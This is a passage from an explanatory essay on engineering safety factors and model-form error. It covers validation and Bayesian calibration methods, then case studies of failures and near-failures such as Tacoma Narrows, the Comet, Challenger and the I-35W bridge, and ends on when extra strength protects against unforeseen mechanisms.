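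To estimate the numerical error, they solve the equations with 128, 256 and 512 cells along the tunnel and get 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 kelvin. Doubling the number of cells cuts the error to about a quarter, so they estimate that infinitely many cells would give 85.998 kelvin. The result with 128 cells, the number they use for all the other runs, is therefore about 0.69 kelvin too low. They multiply this error by a safety factor of 1.25, because the estimate could itself be off, and allow for an error of 0.86 kelvin.

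Validation comes next. Roy and Oberkampf invented the measurements for this example, so it demonstrates the method and says nothing about a real tunnel. At a pressure of 10 megapascals, ten measured temperatures range from 78.5 to 86.4 kelvin. The measurements also form a cumulative curve, one that rises in ten steps. Roy and Oberkampf define the model's error as the area between the two curves,

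d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

where F(x) is the model's curve and S(x) is the measured one. The area is in kelvin, and if the curves do not cross, it equals the difference between their averages. The measurements average 82.4 and the model about 85.3, and the area comes out at 2.89.

Every mismatch in the area counts as model-form error, whatever its source, so random measurement errors can make a good model look worse. But when the prediction is a p-box, a measurement inside the box adds no area, so a model with vaguer inputs can have a smaller area.

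The tunnel will run at 20 megapascals, but the tests stop at 12. The areas at 7, 10 and 12 megapascals are 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 kelvin. A straight line fitted to these points gives 2.30 at 20 megapascals, and Roy and Oberkampf add 0.97 because a line based on three points is uncertain so far from the data. They then widen the p-box on each side by this total of 3.27 kelvin, plus 0.86 for numerical error. In the widened box, the probability that the air falls below 80 kelvin is between 0 and 25 percent, so the margin of 5.3 kelvin was too small and the tunnel needs hotter air.

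Roy and Oberkampf prefer this to calibrating the model until it fits the tests, because decision-makers can see how much of the uncertainty comes from the model's errors. In their limited experience, model-form uncertainty dominates the total even when the model is fairly accurate.

### A term for what the model gets wrong

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, two statisticians, proposed in 2001 to write the model's error into the equation itself:

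y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here y is a measurement made under conditions x, and η(x, θ) is the model's prediction. θ stands for physical constants whose values the analyst wants to learn, and is unrelated to the θ in the building codes. The discrepancy δ(x) is the error that would remain under conditions x even if every constant in θ had its true value.

The analyst starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and the possible shapes of δ, and uses the measurements to update them. For δ, the analyst usually starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which neighbouring points tend to have similar values.

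Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) show what can happen without δ. They imagine a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The analyst's model is a straight line, work = βx, where β is now the machine's efficiency and has a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), slightly less than the line. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives estimates of β from a model without a discrepancy term, with their standard deviations:

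| Number of measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |

All six estimates are too low, and more data reduces their uncertainty without correcting them. With 11 measurements at efforts from 0.1 to 4, the true value is about 3 standard deviations from the estimate, and with 91 it is more than 6. Someone who tested the machine only at low efforts would also get a different value for the constant than someone who tested it only at high efforts, though it should be the same for both.

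Disagreement between data and model can be a useful warning. The review *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the differences follow a smooth pattern instead of scattering randomly, or when predictions get worse under new conditions.

When O'Hagan adds δ to the machine's model, the estimate of β becomes much less certain, and more data no longer makes it falsely precise. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) shows the same widening in another tutorial example. The machine model's predictions become accurate within the tested range and improve with more data. But the estimate of β still misses 0.65, because the data cannot separate β from δ. One curve δ would make up the difference exactly if β were 0.6, and another would if β were 0.7.

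Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan need realistic assumptions about the discrepancy, δ, to recover the true value. O'Hagan requires that δ be zero at zero effort, start out flat and then decrease. These conditions describe friction, so the analyst has to know roughly what the model is missing before the method can find the right efficiency.

### Beyond the tested conditions

Much engineering analysis aims to predict what will happen under untested conditions, where each of these methods can fail. V&V 20 compares a model with a measurement at one set of conditions. An engineer who relies on the result under other conditions needs some other reason to think that the error stays similar.

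Without a discrepancy term, the model of the simple machine predicts badly at high effort. The estimate from 91 measurements, 0.571, implies that an effort of 20 will produce 11.4 units of work, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, but the machine produces 6.5. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) describes the same problem when a model that leaves out a nonlinear effect is fitted to 100 measurements at values of x between 0 and 2. The fitted parameters are wrong. As x increases beyond 2, the prediction moves further from the truth, but the stated uncertainty does not grow to reflect this.

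Far from the data, Kennedy and O'Hagan's term δ usually leaves the model's prediction uncorrected. With no data nearby to estimate δ, an ordinary Gaussian process returns to its starting assumption, usually that δ averages zero. The error bounds widen, but O'Hagan warns that they may still be too narrow.

Roy and Oberkampf's straight line has a different weakness. The air along the tunnel wall flows smoothly in all three of their tests, but it may be turbulent at 20 megapascals. Their range of radii allows for one effect of turbulence. However, the line through the areas slopes downwards, so it predicts that the model will become more accurate as the tunnel approaches a kind of flow that none of the tests included. They acknowledge that some model-form errors are hard to identify, particularly in very large extrapolations or when the system suffers unexpected damage or misuse. Their method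 also does not cover cases where the available measurements are of a different quantity or a distantly related system.

Extrapolation sometimes works. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes a computer model of the forces on a car's suspension as it drives over a pothole. Engineers estimated the model's discrepancy from seven test drives of one vehicle, then applied the same correction to a new type of vehicle. When they later drove the new vehicle over the track, the corrected predictions were considerably better than the model's alone. But the two vehicles were similar enough to share a basic computer model, and the engineers had physical reasons for choosing the form of the correction.

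The Council's example of falling balls shows why a model's form matters. A model with gravity but no air resistance predicts drop times that are too short for a basketball. Analysts can correct it by adding some time for every metre of height, with more for less dense balls, and the corrected model fits drops of up to 60 metres well. But it does not reproduce the fact that a ball stops accelerating if it falls for long enough. A model with air resistance in its equation of motion does reproduce this, so it is more trustworthy for higher drops. Even that model may be inaccurate for a softball if the softball's surface differs from those of the tested balls.

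Several recent studies put the error term inside the model, next to the doubtful assumption. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* argues that an embedded correction can carry over to quantities that nobody can measure, whereas a correction to the output cannot. Andrés Arcones and Unger (2025) also favour embedding, because overconfident models do not transfer their uncertainty reliably from one quantity to another. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) reports progress on extrapolation where reliable physical equations contain a less reliable part, but considers the problem largely unsolved for purely machine-learned models.

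Li and Xiong (2026) claim in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that existing calibration methods largely fail at extrapolation, and that their method makes it reliable by separating the physical constants from the discrepancy more accurately. In one application, it predicted a system's behaviour at temperatures far above those in the data. This is encouraging for errors that are already partly visible in the tests, but it is weaker evidence about a mechanism that begins only outside the tested conditions.

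Test data can contain no trace of a model's error, as the upright rod shows. Its designer might first test the crushing formula on pieces of the same rod 40 to 80 millimetres long, which would all crush at close to the predicted load. The comparison error would be small, the two cumulative curves would almost coincide and the estimated discrepancy would be near zero. The designer could not tell from these data that a 1.5-metre rod fails at less than a tenth of the predicted load.

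Roy and Oberkampf's method would add some uncertainty for extrapolating from 80 millimetres to 1.5 metres. If the differences between test and prediction scatter by 0.1 kilonewtons around the fitted line, three tests give an allowance of about 65 kilonewtons at full length, enough to make a designer hesitate. With 30 tests over the same range of lengths, the allowance shrinks to 4.5 kilonewtons, while the true error is still about 72. The allowance was wide at first because the designer had so few tests. The 27 extra tests narrowed it but provided no information about buckling, because they were also on short rods.

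The National Research Council concludes that simply calling a model "validated" is unjustified. It wants a statement of which quantity the model predicts, how accurately, and under what conditions. For the crushing formula, the statement might be that it predicts the failure load of steel rods 20 millimetres thick and 40 to 80 millimetres long to within 1 kilonewton. A designer could then see that the validation does not cover a rod 1.5 metres long.

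## What happened when structures failed in ways their designers had not modelled?

Real structures have failed through mechanisms that their designers left out of the strength calculation. Investigators have described four of these failures in detail, those of a suspension bridge, an airliner, a set of floodwalls and a rocket booster. In most of them, engineers already knew something about the mechanism and had a reason for not worrying about it.

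### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 as the third-longest suspension bridge in the world. Its designers treated the wind as a steady sideways push. After the bridge collapsed, the US government asked three leading engineers, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, to investigate. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), they concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers of such bridges usually considered (quoted in Griggs, 2022).

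The wind that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows bridge blew at about 40 miles per hour, according to The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows bridge*. The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so a bridge that could withstand a steady wind of 100 miles per hour would have a safety factor of 6.25 against a steady wind of 40.

Earlier suspension bridges had open trusses along the roadway, which let the wind through. The Tacoma bridge had solid plate girders, so the wind had to flow above and below them. When the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushed the deck further in the direction in which it was already moving. A simple equation for the angle of twist θ is

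I θ″ + (c − a) θ′ + k θ = 0

Here I is the deck's inertia, k its stiffness, c the damping from friction in the structure and a the effect of the wind. The motion dies away if a is smaller than c, but a increases with wind speed, and once it exceeds c each swing is larger than the last.

The strength of the steel does not appear in this equation. Suppose each swing is 1 percent larger than the one before and takes five seconds. Their size then doubles every 70 swings, so a bridge that could survive twice as much twisting would last about six minutes longer. Real oscillations grow less regularly and may level off, but extra strength does not stop them from starting. A stiffer deck, or one that lets the wind through, can prevent them up to a higher wind speed.

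Engineers agreed that wind-driven motion had destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge before they agreed on the mechanism. The 1941 investigators blamed the "random action of turbulent wind", according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. Others have blamed resonance, in which gusts or whirls of air happen to match the bridge's natural rhythm. *Structure* magazine rejects this explanation because the wind at the site varied too much to supply a regular rhythm.

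Whether the mechanism was unknown depends on how precisely one describes it. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, Virginia, in 1854, and people could see the Tacoma bridge moving before it fell. But engineers did not think the motion threatened the structure, and they had no theory with which they could have predicted that it did. In the blog post *Factors of safety*, the engineer Dr. Drang (2025) calls the collapse a failure of the entire profession rather than of particular engineers.

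### The Comet's pressure cabin

In May 1952, the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the pressure difference between the inside and outside of the cabin was about 50 percent greater than usual. This difference, called the working pressure, or P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch.

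The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of a British court of inquiry, describes the cabin's margins. British rules required a design pressure of 2P, at which the material could reach its breaking strength. De Havilland used 2.5P and tested sections of the cabin to 2P, partly to guard against the failure of windows and doors, and partly because it believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail through fatigue after repeated flights at P. The Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness rules, shared this belief. De Havilland was therefore deliberately using a static safety factor to protect against fatigue, which it had not calculated.

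In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. In April another crashed near Naples after 900. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment put a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. It had already made 1,230 real flights, and it burst after 1,830 simulated ones. The failure began at the corner of a window, where the investigators found signs of fatigue.

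The court concluded that fatigue had also burst the cabin at Elba and ruled out excess pressure as a probable cause. The cabin had therefore failed at no more than about 40 percent of its design pressure. Nobody could recover any wreckage from the Naples crash, and the responsible minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer about it (Hansard, 1955).

De Havilland had estimated the average stress near the window corners at 28,000 pounds per square inch, less than half the 65,000 at which the skin would break. The RAE attached strain gauges and estimated 43,000 at the edge of the skin, so the static safety factor there was about 1.5 instead of 2.3. This was still enough to keep the skin from breaking on any single flight, but not to protect it against fatigue.

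### How an overload made the test cabin last longer

De Havilland had also tested the cabin for fatigue. By September 1953 the front section had withstood 18,000 applications of P before a crack at a window corner ended the test. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so there seemed to be a safety factor of more than 20 on the flights made so far and 1.8 on the planned life of 10,000 flights.

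But de Havilland had earlier raised the pressure in the same section to 2P twice, and to between P and 2P nearly twenty times. Suppose the metal at the edge of a window begins to stretch permanently at 55,000 pounds per square inch. The stress there is 43,000 at P and would be 86,000 at 2P if the metal still behaved elastically. Instead, the metal stretches and the stress stays near 55,000.

Most of the surrounding skin has not stretched permanently, so when the pressure comes off, it springs back and squeezes the stretched metal, which is now slightly too large for its place. The stress at the edge falls by the full 86,000, from 55,000 in tension to 31,000 in compression. The next time the pressure rises to P, the stress goes up by 43,000 and reaches only 12,000 in tension. Fatigue cracks grow mainly when tension pulls them open, so the metal at the edge lasts much longer than before.

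The Comets in service had never undergone this overpressure. The highest pressure applied to the cabin in the RAE's tank was 1⅓P. The court's technical advisers thought the earlier overpressure explained at least part of the difference between the test section's 18,000 cycles and the cabin's 3,060, but had no direct proof. They also noted that a stiff bulkhead near the test section's windows might have changed the stresses there. De Havilland's chief structural engineer had known that the overpressure might lengthen the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles left an ample margin. The static test that gave the company confidence in the cabin's strength had made the fatigue test unrepresentative of the aircraft in service.

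A single test was weak evidence in any case. According to the court, the lives of nominally identical structures at such high stress can differ by a factor of at least nine. Even without the overpressure, one cabin could last 18,000 cycles and another could fail after 2,000.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, doubted that fatigue was the cause because both lost aircraft had lasted about a third as long as the one tested in the tank. An RAE engineer replied that lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights were well within the usual scatter. Tye could not suggest another cause, and the court agreed with the RAE.

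Engineers already knew about fatigue when de Havilland designed the Comet. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first article on it to 1837, but adds that engineers did not yet understand well how to analyse and test designs for it. De Havilland had tested the Comet's wings for fatigue because aircraft wings had already failed that way in service, but it relied on the static margin for the cabin until 1953. The court did not blame the company for this, because it had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice.

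### The New Orleans floodwalls

When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, much of New Orleans relied on I-walls, which are thin concrete floodwalls on top of steel sheets driven into an earth levee. High water pushes an I-wall towards the land, and the soil has to hold it in place. The US Army Corps of Engineers designed these walls with a safety factor of about 1.3 against a slide through the soil.

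The walls along the city's drainage canals failed below the water level the Corps had designed them for. Sandy Rosenthal's *Levee Failure Clarification*, a letter to an engineering magazine that cites the official investigation, gives a design surge of about 12 feet and an estimated actual surge of about 11. According to PI Process Instrumentation's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina*, investigators found that walls at four sites failed before the water reached the design level: one on the 17th Street Canal, two on the London Avenue Canal and one on the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal.

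At all four sites, the rising water bent the wall towards the land and opened a gap between the wall and the soil on the canal side. Water then filled the gap and also pressed on the buried part of the wall. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), which reviewed the investigation, said that the gap effectively cut the levee in half. According to PI Process Instrumentation's *ASCE Says NO Levees Remain in Question*, the ASCE also found that the design calculations for the 17th Street wall had not allowed for a gap.

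With a safety factor of 1.3, the soil will slide if it loses more than 23 percent of its calculated resistance. Once the gap has opened, the soil on the canal side no longer helps to hold the wall. If that soil supplied a quarter of the resistance, the factor falls to 0.98 before counting the extra push from the water in the gap.

The gap was only part of the explanation. According to *Stability of I-Walls in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina*, the 17th Street wall failed because weak clay gave way beneath it. At the southern London Avenue breach, flowing water carried away the sand that supported the wall. At the northern one, high water pressure weakened the loose sand. The Corps also acknowledged that the soils were too weak for the forces on them. At 17th Street, as at Sleipner A, an error in the inputs may therefore have combined with an error in the model, and a better estimate of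 the clay's strength would have corrected only the input error.

The failure was at least partly foreseeable, which suggests that the designers left out a mechanism they could have known about. The I-wall study finds that modern soil mechanics can explain each breach in hindsight. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Sees Design Issue in Failures of Levees* reports that the investigators retreated from an earlier claim that the Corps had lacked the research to predict such a failure. Seed, Bea and colleagues, in *New Orleans and Hurricane Katrina. III*, report that water entered the city through the 17th Street breach for two and a half days, long after most of the surge had subsided.

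### The Challenger booster seal

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters and had to keep hot gas from escaping when the fuel ignited. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, assumed that the gas pressure would close the joints more tightly. According to Physics Today, a gap instead appeared in the seals under pressure in early tests in 1977. Two NASA engineers urged a redesign, but the agency rejected their advice.

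On some later flights, hot gas eroded the rings or leaked past them. Engineers called these leaks blow-by. One launch at 53°F (12°C) caused severe erosion. Thiokol's tests then showed that cold rubber sprang back into shape more slowly, so a cold ring was slower to fill a gap as it opened.

Temperatures fell below freezing before the shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986. Nautilus' *How Richard Feynman Found the Root of the Challenger Disaster* recounts that Thiokol engineers warned NASA the day before the launch about the combined risk of cold and O-ring erosion. A booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The booster had not exceeded its normal operating pressure. NASA had known for almost nine years that the joint opened under pressure, and it knew from its own flights that the O-rings were being damaged.

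NASA officials had nevertheless believed they had a safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman reconstructs their reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which he wrote for the commission that investigated the accident. On an earlier flight, gas had burned through one-third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. The officials therefore claimed a "safety factor of three".

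Feynman compares this to a new bridge whose beams crack one-third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge was not supposed to crack at all, so its design has failed, and it does not have a safety factor of three just because the cracks went no further.

### Why the officials' factor was not a margin

A safety factor is based on the load that designers expect, and the designers of the booster joint expected no erosion. The officials based theirs on the damage they had observed, which would have made sense only if they had known that the next flight would do no worse damage. But the erosion varied between flights and between joints, and nobody understood why.

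They could not have gotten a warning from their calculation either. If the next flight had burned through two-thirds of the ring's radius, the factor would have been 1.5, and at nine-tenths it would have been 1.1. This method gives every surviving ring a factor above 1, so the first result below 1 comes from the flight on which the ring fails.

NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it rested partly on curve fitting. It assumed that the depth of erosion increased with the heat raised to the power 0.58, so doubling the heat would multiply the erosion by about 1.5. Some data points showed twice the erosion given by the fitted curve. Starting from erosion of 1/3 of the radius, a flight with twice the heat and erosion at the upper edge of this scatter could therefore burn through the whole radius (1/3 × 1.5 × 2). Feynman adds that the strength of the gas jet was unpredictable because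 it depended on holes in the putty that protected the ring. Blow-by also showed that a ring could fail without burning through, a mechanism that the factor of three did not cover.

Feynman found similar reasoning about the turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule allowed an engine to run for at most half as long as two test engines had run without failure, and US civil aviation rules counted a cracked blade as a failure. Blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, so the limit under these rules would have been about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. Some later tests produced cracks after 1,150 seconds.

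Engineers can legitimately calculate a margin for a damaged part. A blade may run safely for some time between the first crack and the final break, and aviation regulators were considering rules that would count this time. Feynman accepts this approach, but only when engineers have tested the material thoroughly and can predict the crack's growth with established models, within the range of past experience. They can then compare the expected damage with what the part will tolerate. The officials had no such prediction of damage to the O-rings.

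### Success and the next design

P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker's *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977) compares the collapses of the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge in Canada (1907) and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. In each case, engineers had taken a successful type of bridge and made it longer, lighter or more slender. An effect that had been too small to matter in the earlier bridges became large enough to bring down the new one. The effect was buckling at Quebec and oscillation in the wind at Tacoma.

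The rod from the earlier example fails by crushing if it is shorter than about 44 centimetres and by buckling if it is longer, so a designer could build many short rods without ever seeing one buckle. Dr. Drang notes that after a long run of success, engineers sometimes decide that their designs are too conservative and that they can trim the safety factor.

But Sibly and Walker started with famous collapses, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Famous bridges are often unusually long or daring, so a study of famous collapses will mostly find extended designs. Ordinary bridges often fail for other reasons, such as floods washing away the riverbed under their piers.

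Their method also leaves out extended designs that survived. The George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931, nearly doubled the record span. It had no stiffening truss for its first three decades, but its weight kept it steady. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, also in New York, opened in 1939 with solid plate girders like those at Tacoma. It moved in the wind too, but engineers stiffened it and it still stands. Measuring the risk of extending a design would require a count of all bridges built by extending earlier designs. Four collapses would mean a risk of 10 percent if there were forty such bridges, but only 1 percent if there were four hundred.

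The Comet fits the pattern well, though it was not part of their study. De Havilland used established design methods at a higher cabin pressure, and fatigue in the cabin became the critical factor. The New Orleans walls fit poorly, because their failure depended on soil and a gap rather than unprecedented size. At Challenger, the first tests had already revealed the fault in the joint. The run of successful flights made officials more willing to accept the damage, though it did not conceal the fault.

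The pattern therefore gives designers a reason to ask which neglected effects grow fastest when they enlarge or lighten a structure, but they cannot use it to estimate how likely the next structure is to fail. The Comet, the floodwalls and Challenger are also a biased sample, because governments hold inquiries into disasters. They seldom hold one when spare strength carries a structure through something its designers never considered, and sometimes nobody notices that this has happened.

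## When does extra strength help against a failure nobody foresaw?

There is a short argument that a safety factor cannot protect a structure against a failure mechanism missing from its designers' analysis:

1. A safety factor compares a structure's strength against one stated mechanism with the load its designers expect.
2. Nobody has calculated the structure's strength against a missing mechanism, so nobody has set a factor against it.
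3. Making the structure stronger against the stated mechanism does not make it more resistant to the missing one.
4. Raising the factor therefore does not make failure through the missing mechanism any less likely.

The first two premises follow from the definition of a safety factor. The third is a claim about physics, and the upright rod shows that it can be true or false. Stronger steel doubled the rod's safety factor against crushing but left its buckling load at 6.9 kilonewtons, well below the 20 it had to carry. The designer could also double the factor by thickening the rod from 20 to 28.3 millimetres. Crushing strength rises with the square of the diameter, so it doubles, but the buckling load rises with the fourth power, so it quadruples to 27.6 kilonewtons. The thicker rod can therefore carry the load, even though its designer never considered buckling.

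The argument therefore refutes only the view that extra strength always protects against mechanisms missing from the model. Hansson's broad account, in which a safety factor also covers unknown mechanisms, can still be correct if the third premise is false often enough to matter.

### Airliners beyond their limit loads

In February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one of its four engines lost power. The captain did not use the rudder to counteract the uneven thrust. The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud, where he could not tell which way up it was, and he regained control only at about 9,500 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives peak accelerations of 4.8 and 5.1 times gravity. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously hurt, and nobody died.

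The figure of 5.1 makes the load on the wings look larger than it was, because the aircraft weighed only about 440,000 pounds at the time, so the lift was about 2.2 million pounds. If engineers had designed the wings for 2.5 times a maximum weight of 700,000 pounds, which would be typical for an airliner of this size, the limit load would have been 1.75 million pounds and the ultimate load about 2.6 million. On this rough estimate, the load exceeded the limit by 28 percent but stayed within the safety factor of 1.5. The wings were permanently bent upward by 2 to 3 inches at the tips, which was within the manufacturer's tolerance.

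Air loads tore off the outer 10 or 11 feet of the tail's left horizontal stabiliser and a large piece of the right one. Those parts did not have enough spare strength, but the aircraft survived because it could fly without the missing pieces.

Zipay and colleagues describe a similar escape from April 1979. TWA Flight 841, a Boeing 727, rolled out of control at 39,000 feet over Michigan and lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, exceeding the airframe's speed limit. The crew regained control at about 5,000 feet and landed. The plane had substantial structural damage, but all 89 people on board survived.

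Zipay and colleagues cite these escapes as examples of what the 1.5 factor is for, not as luck, since nobody can anticipate every load an aircraft will meet. The 747's wing designers did not need to imagine a captain disoriented in cloud, because his mistake affected the wing only by increasing the lift on it, and they had already calculated how much lift the wing could bear.

The same authors also list seven airliners that broke up in flight after exceeding their limit loads. One was a Boeing 707 that hit violent turbulence over Gotemba, Japan, in 1966, and another was a Fokker F28 that flew into a tornado near Rotterdam in 1981. Neither list is complete, so we can't use them to estimate how often a factor of 1.5 is enough.

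### An earthquake larger than the design assumed

On 16 July 2007, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck about 16 kilometres from Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power plant. The peak sideways acceleration at the foundation was about 2.5 times the design value at one of the plant's seven reactor buildings and about 3.6 times at another. The three reactors running at full power and a fourth that was starting up all shut down automatically.

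Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the plant three weeks later. *Preliminary Findings and Lessons Learned from the 16 July 2007 Earthquake* (IAEA, 2007) reports that they found no significant visible damage to the structures and equipment needed for safety. They thought that cautious assumptions at several stages of the design had probably combined to make up for underestimating the earthquake. But they had not yet seen inside the reactor vessels, and they warned of possible hidden damage. A second visit broadly confirmed the first findings (IAEA, 2008), and a third confirmed that the plant had behaved safely.

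Parts of the plant not needed for safety, which designers generally build to lower seismic standards, did much worse. Soil shifted, anchorages failed, oil leaked and a transformer caught fire. This contrast supports the experts' explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because stronger equipment does not stop the ground beneath it from sinking.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is good evidence that a reserve can cover a serious error in a model, but not that it can cover a failure mechanism the model omits. The designers knew that shaking could break walls and pipes, but they underestimated how strongly the ground would shake. The predicted shaking was an input to the wall-strength calculations, so the error had the same effect as an unusually high load.

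### Forty years on plates of half the required thickness

The I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis opened in 1967 and collapsed into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people. Gusset plates, flat sheets of steel riveted to both sides of each joint, connected the horizontal, vertical and diagonal members of its main span. According to the NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the plates at the joint that failed first were half an inch thick and should have been about an inch.

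The only surviving calculations for these plates come from the preliminary design. They cover the force passing from one horizontal member to the next, and by that check the plates looked stronger than they needed to be. They leave out the force from the diagonals, which was much larger and tended to shear the plates. The design firm knew how to calculate this force and had done so for other plates on the same bridge.

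The bridge stood because the design rules limited the stress in the steel to 55 percent of the stress at which it yields, a safety factor of at least 1.8. Under the full design load, the average stress in plates of half the required thickness could therefore reach about 110 percent of the yield stress, but for most of the bridge's life the load was lower. In the most heavily loaded diagonal at the joint, the bridge's own weight produced 77 percent of the design load in 1967. A thicker deck raised this to 90 percent in 1977, and new barriers raised it to 95 percent in 1998.

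On the day of the collapse, contractors had placed sand, gravel and vehicles above the joint. These added about 3 percent to the bridge's weight, but they brought the force in the diagonal to 105 percent of its design value. According to the NTSB's computer models, small areas of the plates had been yielding since the bridge opened, but the surrounding steel had held them in place. As the load grew, these areas spread until the end of the diagonal slid sideways and the plates tore.

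Engineers had recalculated the bridge's capacity for both renovations, but they left out the gusset plates because they assumed joints were stronger than the members they connect. After the collapse, the state transportation department analysed the construction load, again without the plates, and found that the bridge should have held. The reserve strength had hidden the design error, and the owners had then used up that reserve without knowing it.

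Zipay and colleagues, who exclude errors in analysis from what the safety factor covers, would probably attribute those forty years to serendipity. Their rule is sound for designers, because the reserve in the plates was already meant for heavy traffic and other overloads. But the bridge's survival still depended on the size of the factor. If the designers had made the same mistake with no reserve, and the plates had been 45 percent thinner, the bridge's own weight would have stressed them to about 1.5 times yield. The bridge would probably have fallen before it opened.

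### Three conditions

Suppose the designers expect a load S on a part and give it a strength of nS, where n is the safety factor. Something they did not foresee raises the load by a fraction a and lowers the strength by a fraction b. The part survives if its remaining strength is at least as large as the real load:

n(1 − b) ≥ 1 + a

or, rearranged,

n ≥ (1 + a) / (1 − b)

The factor n matters only if the unforeseen cause acts through the load path that the extra strength reinforces, meaning the chain of parts that carries the force. The captain's mistake acted through the wing, and the forces from the diagonals acted through the same plates as the force the designers had checked. If the plates had been an inch thick for any reason, even because the designers had applied an exaggerated factor to the wrong force, the bridge would probably have stood. At Tacoma Narrows, by contrast, stronger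 steel would not have stopped the wind from twisting the deck.

For extra strength to help, it must also always increase resistance to the failure. The inequality assumes this by holding a and b fixed as n increases. If extra metal makes a part heavier, stiffer or more brittle, a or b may grow with n.

Finally, the unforeseen effect has to be smaller than the reserve of strength. A factor of 1.5 covers an overload of up to 50 percent on a sound part, or the expected load on a part that is up to a third too weak. It may not cover both at once. A load 25 percent too high on a part 20 percent too weak requires a factor of 1.25/0.8, or about 1.56, although 1.5 would be enough for either problem alone.

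Designers can't check these conditions for a cause nobody has thought of, but they can ask which forms of extra strength are likely to help against more causes. A thicker rod resists buckling and takes longer to rust through, whereas a rod of stronger steel may do neither.

### When added material does nothing or does harm

The design rules called for a stiffener along one edge of the I-35W bridge's gusset plates, but the designers left it out. The NTSB found that the plates would have been inadequate even with the stiffener, because the areas around the diagonals would still have yielded. The thicker concrete deck also added material, and it accounted for about 13 percent of the force in the diagonal when the bridge collapsed.

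Extra metal can also hide damage. China Airlines Flight 611, a Boeing 747-200, broke up at about 35,000 feet in May 2002, according to the Aviation Safety Council's *CI611 Accident Investigation Factual Data Report* (2003). Its tail had struck the runway in 1980, and the repair included a doubler, an extra sheet of metal riveted over the skin. Flight Safety Foundation (2005) reports that fatigue cracks, the longest 15.1 inches, grew from scratches beneath the doubler. The doubler did not stop the cracks, and it hid them from anyone inspecting the outside of the aircraft.

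Thick steel can fracture more easily than thin steel. At the tip of a crack in a thin plate, the metal can contract sideways as it stretches, and this stretching absorbs energy. In a thick plate, the surrounding metal prevents the contraction, so the crack can spread at a lower stress. A thicker plate can usually still carry a larger load, because the load is spread over more metal. But welds shrink as they cool and can leave stresses close to the steel's yield strength in a plate of any thickness, so extra thickness may give no protection against those stresses and only make the steel more brittle.

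In an earthquake, a stiffer column takes more force. Suppose the shaking moves one floor sideways by a set distance relative to the floor below, so every column between them must bend by that amount. A square column's stiffness rises with the fourth power of its width, but its bending strength rises only with the cube. A column 20 percent wider than its neighbours is about 1.7 times as strong but takes about 2.1 times the force, so it breaks at a smaller movement. Widening all the columns may still make the building safer, because the floors then move less.

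Stiffness also affects vibration. On the Space Shuttle's first flight, as Zipay and colleagues report, the pressure wave from the igniting boosters had a higher frequency than engineers expected. It matched a frequency at which the orbiter naturally bends, and engineers later found a buckled strut. For a steady vibration, ignoring damping,

peak force in the structure = applied force / |1 − (f/f₀)²|

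where f is the frequency of the vibration and f₀ the structure's natural frequency. If f is 5 cycles per second and f₀ is 4, the structure has to bear about 1.8 times the applied force. Making it 44 percent stiffer without adding weight raises f₀ to 4.8, and the force to nearly 12 times the applied force. Damping would reduce this number, but the stiffer structure could still be the one that breaks.

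### A floor under the probability of failure

A structure's probability of failure has a part that the designers have modelled and a part that they have omitted:

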